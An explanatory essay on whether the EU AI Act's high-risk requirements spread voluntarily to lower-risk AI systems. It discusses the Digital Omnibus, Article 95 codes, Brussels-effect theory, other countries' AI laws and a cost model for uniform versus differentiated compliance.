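# Whether strict rules for high-risk AI spread voluntarily to lower-risk systems

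## What EU law requires of high-risk AI and leaves optional for other AI

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and places almost none on most others. The legislators hoped that firms would voluntarily apply some of the high-risk duties to their other AI systems, but it is uncertain whether they will.

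A software company might sell employers two AI products, one that screens CVs and ranks applicants and another that summarises meetings. The CV tool is high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of the category. The meeting summariser is not high-risk. For the CV tool, the company will have to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and make sure that a person can oversee the system and overrule it. It can choose to do the same for the summariser. The two products may share engineers, code, a language model and many customers, so a single procedure could well be simpler. It could also waste money, since a bad meeting summary rarely leads to anyone losing a job.

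Under the Act, this company is a provider, meaning anyone who develops an AI system or puts their own name on it. The employers who buy and use the tools are deployers. Most of the heavy duties fall on providers.

### The tiers and the two routes into the high-risk category

The Commission describes four levels of risk. At the top are nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems come next. Below them are systems that pose a transparency risk, such as chatbots and image generators, and at the bottom are systems with minimal or no risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament's staff updated in October 2026, labels this bottom level "not regulated". According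 to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Any permitted system outside the high-risk category, like the summariser, is a lower-risk system, whether or not it carries transparency duties. (General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models underneath many products, have their own chapter in the Act, with duties that attach to the model and not to a particular use.)

A system can be classed as high-risk through product safety law or because of its use. The product route, in Article 6(1) and Annex I, covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if product law requires an outside body to check the product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second route, in Article 6(2) and Annex III, covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and the management of workers, exam scoring, credit scoring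 and remote biometric identification. The CV tool falls under Annex III. A provider can exempt some systems under Article 6(3) if they pose no significant risk.

Annex III lists uses rather than technologies, so the company's two products can fall into different risk categories even if they run on the same language model. If the company marketed the summariser as a way to rank candidates from their job interviews, the summariser would become a high-risk recruitment tool.

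*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which AI in products counts as high-risk by narrowing the Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### What a high-risk system must have

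Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. For the CV tool they come to this:

- Risk management: the European Commission's *Article 9* text calls for a "continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life, in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them to an acceptable level, and tests the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that it fixed beforehand.
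- Data governance: training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and under the European Commission's *Article 10* text the provider must also examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Documentation: the provider must write a technical file before sale and keep it up to date, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation* sets out, and the list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's purpose, its versions and its connections to other software and hardware.
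- Logging: the system must record events automatically throughout its life, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* ties the choice of events to spotting risky situations and monitoring the system once it is in use.
- Information for deployers: an employer must be able to interpret the tool's output and use it properly, with the help of the instructions for use that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* describes.
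- Human oversight: under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: Article 15 requires an appropriate level of all three, so that the tool ranks applicants reliably and withstands errors and attacks.

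Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for how the company designs, tests, documents and monitors its high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus lets companies scale this system to their size, and small and medium-sized firms may meet parts of it in a simplified form. Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates before sale that the AI system meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. According to the recitals to the Omnibus (the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles), outside assessors currently have a role within Annex III only for biometric systems. The CV company would therefore assess its own tool, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the tool in an EU database. After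 the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

Some of these duties are easier than others for a company to extend to a second product. Logs and a stop function are built into one piece of software, so developers would have to build them again for the summariser. A quality management system consists of company procedures, which could in principle cover everything the company makes. The company cannot extend the Act's CE marking to the summariser, because the marking certifies conformity with duties that do not apply to it.

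In the same recitals, the legislators described the risks behind the requirements as inherent to AI systems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. These risks also arise outside recruitment. A summariser can attribute a remark to the wrong person, invent a decision that nobody took, or do worse with some accents than with others. The requirements could therefore address problems in lower-risk systems too, but the stakes are usually smaller there, and a company could expect less benefit from meeting them.

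### What binds lower-risk systems anyway

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to content that AI has generated or manipulated. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and about AI-written texts on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed them. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The summariser generates text, so the marking duty could apply to it, subject to the article's exceptions.

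Article 4, on AI literacy, contains one of the few duties that apply to providers and deployers of AI systems in every risk tier. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level of it, so the duty now relies more on firms' own motivation. The European Union justified the change by the burden on smaller enterprises, and added that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not it is legally required.

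The Act's prohibitions also apply to every system, and so does other law. Data protection law, for example, covers the names and voices in a meeting as much as the career history in a CV. "Almost free of duties" therefore describes only a company's position under the AI Act.

The Omnibus made bias testing, a practice required for high-risk AI, easier to adopt for other systems. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, and EU data protection law sharply restricts the use of such sensitive data. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems special permission to use it for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends that permission, under the same strict safeguards, to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The legislators reasoned that harmful bias can arise in those systems too, and gave the example of software that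 scores applications for public permits or licences. But they also specified in the article that it creates no obligation to carry out such checks.

### The codes of conduct in Article 95

*Article 95* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and facilitate voluntary codes of conduct under which firms apply "some or all" of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. Individual providers or deployers, or organisations representing them, may draw up these codes, with or without the involvement of civil society groups and academics. One code may cover several systems with similar purposes. The article separately promotes codes for all AI systems, including high-risk ones, on subjects such as energy use, accessibility and inclusive design. Those subjects go beyond the high-risk requirements,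 so a company that commits to reducing its models' energy use has not thereby adopted any of Articles 9 to 15.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165*, which accompanies the article, the reasoning is that developing other systems in line with the Act's requirements may lead to a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI in the Union. The legislators wanted firms to adapt the requirements to the purpose of the system and to "the lower risk involved". They also wanted firms to draw on existing industry practice such as model cards and data cards, which are short standard descriptions of what a model or data set contains and its limitations. The codes were meant to have clear objectives and performance indicators, so that people could measure whether they work.

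For the summariser, such a code might include a two-page model card instead of the full technical file, logs of errors but not of every event, and a button that lets the user correct a summary before it goes out. This would be much less than the CV tool needs, but it would still meet the legislators' request.

Article 95 has two limits. First, its paragraph on high-risk requirements refers to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains the requirements for the system itself. The quality management system and the conformity assessment are in other sections, so even the official model of voluntary application leaves them out. Second, the article requires public authorities to encourage codes, but a company that follows one gains no presumption that it complies with any law and no protection from fines. It would need other reasons to join, such as savings, customers, reputation or fear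 of liability.

### When the high-risk duties begin

Under the original timetable, the duties for Annex III systems would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that will supervise the rules.

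The legislators adopted the Omnibus in June 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also has a June date, although the Parliament's research note gives the adoption date as 29 May. The final text is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

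Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels merely gained time. This seems largely fair for the burden of high-risk compliance, since Articles 9 to 15 are nearly unchanged. For lower-risk systems, however, the Omnibus made some substantive changes. It softened the AI literacy duty, permitted bias checks and narrowed the definition of a safety component.

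Some high-risk systems will not have to meet the Act's requirements even after the new dates. A system already on the market when its date arrives is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that once one unit has been lawfully sold, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. If the company launches its CV tool in 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the new requirements. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Software changes often, so many vendors will lose the exemption with their next major redesign. Still, for some time after December 2027, some high-risk systems on sale will not meet the high-risk requirements, so it would be odd to expect lower-risk systems to meet them.

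### What would count as spread

Spread means applying high-risk requirements to systems that the law does not subject to them. Suppose the company starts to document and log its summariser as it does the CV tool. If it chose to do so for its own reasons, perhaps because one procedure is cheaper than two, the spread is voluntary. If it did so because a bank refused to buy the summariser without a technical file, the spread is buyer-imposed, since the requirement comes from a contract rather than the law. If the EU changes the law so that meeting summarisers become high-risk, the company is obeying the law, and the change is a legal extension rather than spread.

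Voluntary spread is the hardest of these to prove. Engineers kept logs and wrote documentation long before the AI Act, so logs for a summariser are not evidence of the Act's influence. A change in practice that began after the law would be better evidence, as would documentation for a lower-risk product that follows the headings of Annex IV. A comparison showing that companies that also sell high-risk systems treat their lower-risk ones more strictly than similar companies with no high-risk systems would be stronger still. Signing a code or describing future plans in a survey is weaker evidence because it shows only an intention.

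When buyers impose high-risk rules on lower-risk systems, the evidence is in tender documents, contract clauses and the questionnaires that large customers send to suppliers. How a company treats customers who do not ask helps show whether it also acts voluntarily. If it writes a compliance file for a bank that requires one and then gives it to every customer, a fair count would record the file as imposed and the sharing as voluntary.

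When the EU extends high-risk requirements to more AI by law, the change is published in the Official Journal. For example, Article 7 lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime and required the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. This moves the requirements to another law without extending them, because they will apply to AI in machinery that the Act already classed as high-risk.

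In December 2026 the high-risk duties do not yet apply to any company, so one that already documents its CV tool to the Act's standard is complying early with a coming obligation. Only its treatment of the summariser can show strict rules spreading to a lower-risk system, and for now even that would come before the duties apply. The narrower definition of a safety component may eventually provide a test. Some product makers who had prepared for the high-risk duties will find that their systems no longer count as high-risk, and whether they keep up the preparations will give some indication of how much they value the requirements.

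Spread also has a geographical sense, which the literature on EU regulation discusses far more often. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because firms follow them elsewhere or because other governments copy them. For the software company the two directions look like this:

| Product | Sold and used in the EU | Sold and used only outside the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
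| CV-screening tool | Legal duty from 2 December 2027, unless an older design shelters it | Spread across borders |
| Meeting summariser | Spread across risk categories | Spread across both |

To detect spread across borders, one would compare the CV tool that the company sells in Frankfurt with the one it sells in Chicago, where EU law does not apply. Detecting spread across risk categories requires comparing the CV tool with the summariser in the same city. The first kind of spread could easily occur without the second. For example, the company might ship the compliant CV tool worldwide to avoid maintaining two versions, but write no documentation for the summariser.

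## The Brussels effect and the dispute over AI

The Brussels effect is the best-known explanation of why a company would follow a strict rule where no law requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. She was explaining how rules spread across borders, such as why a manufacturer in Ohio might follow EU chemical rules for goods it sells at home. But much of her argument concerns the cost of running two standards at once, and a company with both high-risk and lower-risk AI systems faces that cost within a single market.

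Bradford calls the effect de facto when firms carry EU rules abroad and de jure when governments copy them. The policy researcher Alex Engler illustrates both with privacy law in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Many websites around the world adopted the EU's rules on cookie consent because one process for everyone was simpler. Multinational companies then opposed national laws that conflicted with their new processes, which partly explains why many countries passed laws similar to the EU's.

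### Bradford's five conditions

Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* lists the five conditions that Bradford thought necessary for the EU to unilaterally set rules for the rest of the world. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies these conditions to AI.

- Market size: firms must earn enough in the EU to comply rather than leave. The European market for AI products is large, and multinational firms, which could carry its rules elsewhere, supply much of it.
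- Regulatory capacity: the EU must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. Siegmann and Anderljung add that customers abroad may take compliance with well-made rules as a sign of a trustworthy product.
- Stringent standards: EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least some points, or following them abroad would change nothing.
- Inelastic targets: the people or firms that a rule targets must not be able to escape it easily. For Bradford, rules on consumer markets meet this condition because consumers, unlike capital, rarely move abroad to avoid a regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung apply the idea to demand, and ask whether customers would keep buying an AI product if the rules made it dearer or less capable.
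- Non-divisibility: it must be impossible, or too expensive, for a firm to keep one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

Roughly, the first four conditions explain why a firm complies in Europe, and the fifth why it also complies elsewhere. Bradford attributes the fifth mainly to economies of scale, since one production process costs less than several. She adds that a single standard helps a company keep a uniform global brand.

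The idea began with car emissions. California has often set stricter limits than the federal government and other states. In the usual account, which Frankenreiter quotes from the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, General Motors builds all its American cars to the Californian standard because customising them for one state would cost more. Writers commonly credit the political scientist David Vogel with naming this the "California effect" in his book *Trading Up* (1995).

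As Frankenreiter points out, Vogel argued that firms which already had to meet the Californian standard had a reason to lobby for similar laws elsewhere, and that such laws could also give them an advantage over local competitors. Vogel did not suggest that carmakers redesigned the cars they sold in states without strict rules. On his account, a driver in Ohio gets a cleaner car only after a legislature acts. Similarly, a vendor that has paid to document its high-risk CV tool might ask the EU to classify a rival's simpler hiring software as high-risk too. If the vendor succeeded, the rules would spread through legislation rather than voluntarily.

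### Spread that saves costs and spread that customers want

Firms can have different reasons for applying a strict rule everywhere. Frankenreiter imagines a company that sells plastic widgets in two countries, East Atlantica and Columbiana. East Atlantica comes to see plastic as a health hazard and requires steel, which costs more and has no other advantage. Plastic stays legal in Columbiana, where customers will not pay extra for steel. Normally the company would make steel widgets for East Atlantica and keep selling plastic ones in Columbiana. But if making both in one factory is expensive enough, it will switch entirely to steel. Frankenreiter calls this a cost-based California effect, and it occurs only if the savings from treating all customers alike exceed the added costs of compliance.

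Customers in Columbiana then pay more for something they did not want. The company might also have preferred to keep selling them plastic if the two product lines had been cheap to separate. So both could be worse off than if Columbiana's own standard had applied in its market. Customers in East Atlantica gain, because a single production line keeps their steel widgets cheaper.

Now suppose that many people in Columbiana would gladly pay more for steel widgets. The company might sell them there to increase its revenue or to build a reputation for safety. In this case, customers benefit on the whole, plastic widgets can stay on sale alongside steel ones, and the company can more easily reverse its decision later. Frankenreiter calls only this kind of spread "voluntary", although no law or contract forces a company to sell the same product everywhere to cut costs either.

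If customers wanted steel all along, it is puzzling that the company waited for a foreign law before offering it. Frankenreiter suggests some explanations. Buyers may be unable to tell good products from bad ones, and a law enforced by inspectors can assure them of quality as a private certificate would. The law may also draw attention to a hazard. Or complying may have required a large one-off investment, after which the company can sell the better product elsewhere at little extra cost. All of these seem plausible for AI, since an employer can hardly tell from the outside whether a vendor has tested its software for bias.

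The distinction affects whether spread is good news. If a company documents its meeting summariser only to avoid running two procedures, its customers may be paying for files that nobody reads. If customers want the documentation, it is probably worth the price. Frankenreiter doubts that cost-based effects are as common as the literature assumes, because his study of privacy policies found that most US online services gave European consumers more protection than they gave Americans.

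### Forecasts for the AI Act

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI equivalent of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Some EU policymakers saw setting a worldwide standard as a central purpose of the AI Act, and while the Act was still a proposal, researchers tried to predict whether it would set one.

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought a de facto effect particularly likely among large US technology companies with high-risk systems. One reason was what they call early forking. If a requirement affects a fundamental choice early in development, a company that wants both compliant and non-compliant versions has to split the product at that point and then maintain two sets of technology. They expected the effect for medical devices, some worker-management systems, certain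 legal software and some biometric categorisation. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and various government systems, whose markets tend to be regional. They considered the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity most likely to spread.

In his Brookings analysis, Engler predicted a more limited effect. He agreed that the rules would spread for AI in manufactured products, where a second version may need a second production line and separate tests. He added that foreign companies and governments would help shape the technical standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. He also expected the rules to spread to large online platforms. LinkedIn's job recommendations, for example, draw on a single worldwide network of users, which makes it difficult for the company to change or document only the European part.

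But Engler doubted that the Brussels effect would extend to software that vendors build for one customer or place at a time. In his example, which is close to the CV tool, a developer of hiring systems trains many models for different job openings, and possibly for different regions and languages. The developer would quite likely follow the Act only for the models used in the EU. As he put it, "code is far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt' industrialized process". The developer might keep logs everywhere, since logging is easy to reuse and the logs are useful to the company. Engler saw less reason to expect the same care with data collection and testing, or with human oversight and active quality management, which could be especially expensive.

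These forecasts overlap more than their conclusions suggest, since both include medical devices and record-keeping. They differ mainly over ordinary business software, where the outcome depends largely on how late in development a vendor can separate the compliant version from the non-compliant one. For several of the Act's requirements, vendors can do this quite late, which supports Engler's forecast. For example, a vendor can leave out the technical file or the human reviewer without changing the model. Bias correction better supports Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, because a vendor that has corrected a model for its European customers has little reason to sell the uncorrected one elsewhere. Nobody can properly check either forecast until the high-risk duties apply.

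Marco Almada and Anca Radu, legal scholars at the University of Luxembourg, raised a different problem. They argue that, as a side effect of its design, the Act could spread without the EU's values. Legislators wrote it as product safety law, and fundamental rights such as equal treatment are hard to express as product requirements. A foreign vendor could therefore copy the technical file and the conformity assessment without giving any stronger protection to the people its system assesses. A similar worry applies inside the EU. If the company writes a technical file for its summariser, that alone does not make the summariser fairer to people with unfamiliar accents.

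### What other governments have done

The de jure forecasts are easier to check, and few governments have copied the Act so far. A survey by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists Peru and Norway. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the EU's but lacks the means to enforce them, and Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law. The UK, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Japan and Switzerland all chose lighter approaches. CEPA attributes this partly to the Act's complexity and the cost of assessing systems before launch. It also cites Almada and Radu's view that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

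Among the larger economies, South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). The act places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, and Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes it as following the EU's and Colorado's laws. But the duties are much lighter. CEPA reports that developers file a risk review with the ministry and don't need an outside audit or extensive technical documentation. It also reports that the maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), compared with up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. According to the US International Trade Administration's guidance for exporters, the ministry is also deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year.

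In November 2026 South Korean companies were still unsure what belonged in the high-impact category. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a talk by the lawyer Kang Ji-won, who said it was unclear whether the category covers insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions other than recruitment. Kang added that companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that fall outside the category but could still harm consumers. If they go ahead, some controls will spread beyond the systems that the law classes as high-impact. This is one lawyer's account of what companies are considering, and the medium-risk group would presumably get lighter controls than the high-impact one. Still, it suggests a motive that Bradford's theory leaves out. When a category is vague, a company may take precautions with systems just outside it in case a regulator later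 interprets the category more broadly.

Brazil has a bill with a similar structure, but it has not become law. The bill sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. In June 2026 the president of the lower house postponed its vote, saying that the text was unfinished and had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Congress then postponed the matter until after the autumn elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 5 November, after the elections, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described it as a bill before the lower house.

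In 2022, Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that resembled the EU's approach. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

Colorado passed a strict law and then withdrew most of it before it took effect. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the state's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI, defined as systems that made or substantially influenced important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. This is close to parts of Annex III, although legislators worried about the same harms could arrive at similar lists without copying Brussels. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act by large majorities. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists the removed requirements, which include the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes,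 impact assessments and reports to the attorney general.

The new Colorado law still has some requirements similar to the EU's for high-risk systems. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and limitations, and people can request human review of an adverse decision. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, almost a year before the EU's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the law narrower than its predecessor but still significant for companies' operations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the attorney general to revisit the draft rules, partly because they have so little time to prepare.

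This record counts against the more ambitious hopes for a de jure effect, but it leaves open whether there is a de facto one, since a vendor could sell its EU-compliant CV tool in Colorado whatever the state legislature decides.

### From borders to risk categories

Bradford's conditions can also be applied to the company that sells a CV tool and a meeting summariser in Frankfurt, if the line between the Act's risk categories is treated as the border. Market size matters in her theory because it keeps firms from leaving. This company already sells in the EU and has to make its CV tool comply, so the share of its business that is high-risk is a more useful measure. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that high-risk products under the draft Act would make up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The high-risk category is therefore rather like a small country with strict laws, and Frankenreiter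 notes that firms often find it rational to comply with such laws only in that country. A company that mainly sells recruitment software is more likely to adopt one standard for all its products than a company with fifty office tools and a single CV screener.

Regulatory capacity partly carries over from the CV tool to the summariser. The authorities that supervise the CV tool cannot demand a technical file for the summariser. But to satisfy them, the company needs staff who can assess risks, test for bias and write documentation, and those staff could also work on the summariser.

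The stringency condition is easily met because the requirements for the CV tool are far stricter than those for the summariser. The two sets of rules also rarely conflict, whereas rules from two different governments may be incompatible. In Frankenreiter's terms, the two sets are nearly nested, meaning that a product that meets the stricter set largely meets the lighter one too. But because the gap in strictness is so large, bringing the summariser up to the stricter standard would take a lot of work.

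Inelasticity is less certain. An employer in Frankfurt cannot easily move its recruitment out of the EU to avoid the Act, but a vendor can change what its software is for. For example, a CV tool may no longer be high-risk if the vendor removes its ranking function.

Non-divisibility is the weakest condition. A company that sells one CV tool in Frankfurt and Chicago has to create a second version to treat the two cities differently. The CV tool and the summariser, however, are already separate products with different names, purposes and instructions. The Act classifies systems by use, so the vendor knows which of them is high-risk without knowing where its customers are. Making the two products uniform would take extra work. Bradford's cost argument therefore gives much less reason to expect whole sets of high-risk requirements to spread to lower-risk systems.

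The Brussels effect may still work for the parts that the products share. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, might ensure that products built on them meet certain EU requirements by default. If the CV tool and the summariser run on the same model, any improvement in its robustness would reach both. Similarly, once the company has built a common logging service for the CV tool, excluding the summariser from it might take extra work.

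## When one strict standard for every system is cheaper than two

A company that sells both high-risk and lower-risk AI can save money either by doing less work on the lower-risk systems or by treating every system alike. Treating them alike can save money because the company needs only one set of procedures and loses less if it misclassifies a system. A short formula can compare the two savings.

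### The formula

Suppose a company has N AI systems and a share h of them is high-risk. It has to treat the high-risk ones strictly in any case, so its choice concerns the other (1 − h)N. It can treat those strictly too, which is uniform compliance, or more lightly, which is differentiation. The choice depends on the following amounts, all measured over the same period:

- c is the cost of treating one system strictly.
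- b is the cost of treating one system lightly, for example with a short model card and a basic test.
- s is the cost of sorting one system, that is, working out whether its use is high-risk.
- T is the cost of running a second track for lower-risk systems, with its own templates, training and checks, however many systems are on it.
- p is the probability that a system the company treated as lower-risk proves to be high-risk, perhaps because the company misread the law.
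- L is the loss when that happens, such as the cost of rebuilding the system or withdrawing it from sale. (Fines and damages also belong here, and they depend on liability law and supervision.)
- v is the extra profit from customers who value strict treatment of a lower-risk system.

The company also has organisation-wide fixed costs F, such as setting up a quality management system. Its total costs are then:

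Uniform compliance: F + Nc − (1 − h)Nv

Differentiation: F + hNc + (1 − h)Nb + Ns + T + (1 − h)NpL

Subtracting what the two have in common and dividing by the number of lower-risk systems gives the condition under which uniform compliance pays:

c − b < pL + v + (Ns + T) / ((1 − h)N)

The left side is the extra cost of strict treatment for one lower-risk system. The right side adds the expected loss that the company avoids, the extra profit from customers, and the system's share of what the company saves by not sorting systems or running a second track. The last term corresponds to non-divisibility in Bradford's theory, since it measures the cost of maintaining two separate standards.

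F is in both totals, so it drops out. It is tempting to think that a company which has already paid for a quality management system might as well use it for everything. But the company has paid for it whatever it does with the meeting summariser. The earlier spending favours uniform compliance only if it makes the next system cheaper to treat strictly, for instance because staff who have written one risk assessment can write another faster. The right value of c is therefore the cost of one more system, which may be well below the average. (A company with no high-risk systems may not have paid F at all. If it wanted to copy the whole strict regime, it would have to add F to the bill.)

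The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of uniform compliance. A company cannot save all of s, because it must still classify its systems to know its duties. For example, only high-risk systems need a declaration of conformity and a CE marking. Strict treatment would not avoid all of L either, because if the summariser proved to be high-risk, the company would have good documentation for it but would still have sold it without the declaration.

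### An illustrative example

A larger version of the software company has 50 AI systems, five of them high-risk (N = 50, h = 0.1). All figures in this example are illustrative. Strict treatment costs €30,000 per system and light treatment €2,000. Sorting costs €1,000 per system, and the second track costs €40,000. Each system that the company treats as lower-risk has a 2% chance of proving high-risk, which would cost the company €200,000. Customers bring in an extra €1,000 for each lower-risk system that the company treats strictly.

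Strict treatment then costs an extra €28,000 per lower-risk system. For each one, the company avoids an expected loss of €4,000, earns €1,000 from customers and saves €2,000 on sorting and the second track (€90,000 divided among 45 systems). The total gain of €7,000 is a quarter of the extra cost, so the full set of requirements does not spread. Across the whole company, applying one strict standard would cost about €1.46 million, while keeping two standards would cost €510,000, including the expected losses from misclassified systems.

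The result is clear for this company, but some companies differ a lot from it. The table gives the gain per lower-risk system for other values of p and h. The full set saves money only where the gain exceeds €28,000.

| Chance of proving high-risk (p) | 10% of systems high-risk | 50% high-risk | 90% high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | €5,000 | €6,600 | €21,000 |
| 2% | €7,000 | €8,600 | €23,000 |
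| 5% | €13,000 | €14,600 | €29,000 |
| 15% | €33,000 | €34,600 | €49,000 |

If 10% of the systems are high-risk, uniform compliance is cheaper only if p exceeds 12.5%, which means the company expects to be wrong about more than one in eight of its lower-risk systems. If p stays at 2%, at least 47 of the 50 systems have to be high-risk. A recruitment software specialist with a few office tools might meet that condition, but a general software company would not.

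Company size matters too, because T, the cost of a second compliance track, is fixed. If the company sold only the CV tool and the summariser, a second track would save money only on the summariser, and uniform compliance would be cheaper if that track cost more than €21,000. But the Act requires so little of a summariser that its track could be a one-page checklist.

A company also doesn't have to treat all its lower-risk systems the same way. The chance of misclassification, p, might be 20% for a tool that summarises job interviews and close to zero for a spell-checker. If the company applied the strict standard only to the interview tool, it would save nothing on sorting or the second track, so p for that tool would have to exceed 13.5% for this to be cheaper. A borderline system could plausibly reach that level. Companies seem more likely to extend strict rules selectively like this than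 to apply them to every system, and this approach resembles the "medium-risk" group that South Korean companies were considering.

A company could also extend only some of the requirements to its lower-risk systems. Suppose documentation and logging cost an extra €3,000 per system and bring half of the €7,000 gain. The company then comes out €500 ahead on each system, so these requirements spread. Half is a guess, but it is reasonable to expect a sizeable share, because existing files and logs would make a misclassified system much quicker to fix and customers can see documentation more easily than robustness.

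However, the bundle pays for itself only narrowly, so it is a close call, unlike the full set. It loses money if p falls below 1.5%. It also loses money if the company saves nothing on sorting, because the total gain is then about €5,900 and half of that is just under €3,000. A company that extends only the bundle may also save little of T, because it still needs a second track for everything else. But if the bundle avoided three quarters of the expected loss and brought in all the extra profit from customers, it would be worth €4,000 even with no savings on sorting or the second track.

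### What strict treatment costs

The example's €30,000 is close to the main official estimate. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, prepared for the Commission before it proposed the Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) divided each of five planned requirements into activities. They estimated the hours for each activity using the German statistical office's standard tables and discussed the results with industry. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated compliance costs of €29,277, or about 17% of the development cost. They expected the 2025 figure to be around 36% lower, or about €18,700, partly because companies would do some of this work without a law and partly because they would get better at it.

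This estimate may be too low because it excludes outside lawyers and consultants and prices in-house labour at €32 an hour, which most experts at one of the study's workshops considered unrepresentative of AI specialists' pay. Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, a planning guide, gives hours and costs that imply a rate of about €120. It budgets €32,000–64,000 for a high-risk system that the provider assesses itself, plus €12,000–25,000 a year. For systems with only transparency duties, it budgets €960–1,920, close to the example's €2,000 for light treatment. These are one company's planning figures, not measured costs, but estimates of b are rare.

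A more recent estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system appears in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site that attributes the figures to the Commission but names no Commission document. According to Mills, the range covers systems already subject to product safety and quality management rules, and other systems would cost more. The CV tool is probably one of those other systems. The range is consistent with the example, but it deserves little weight until someone traces it to a primary source.

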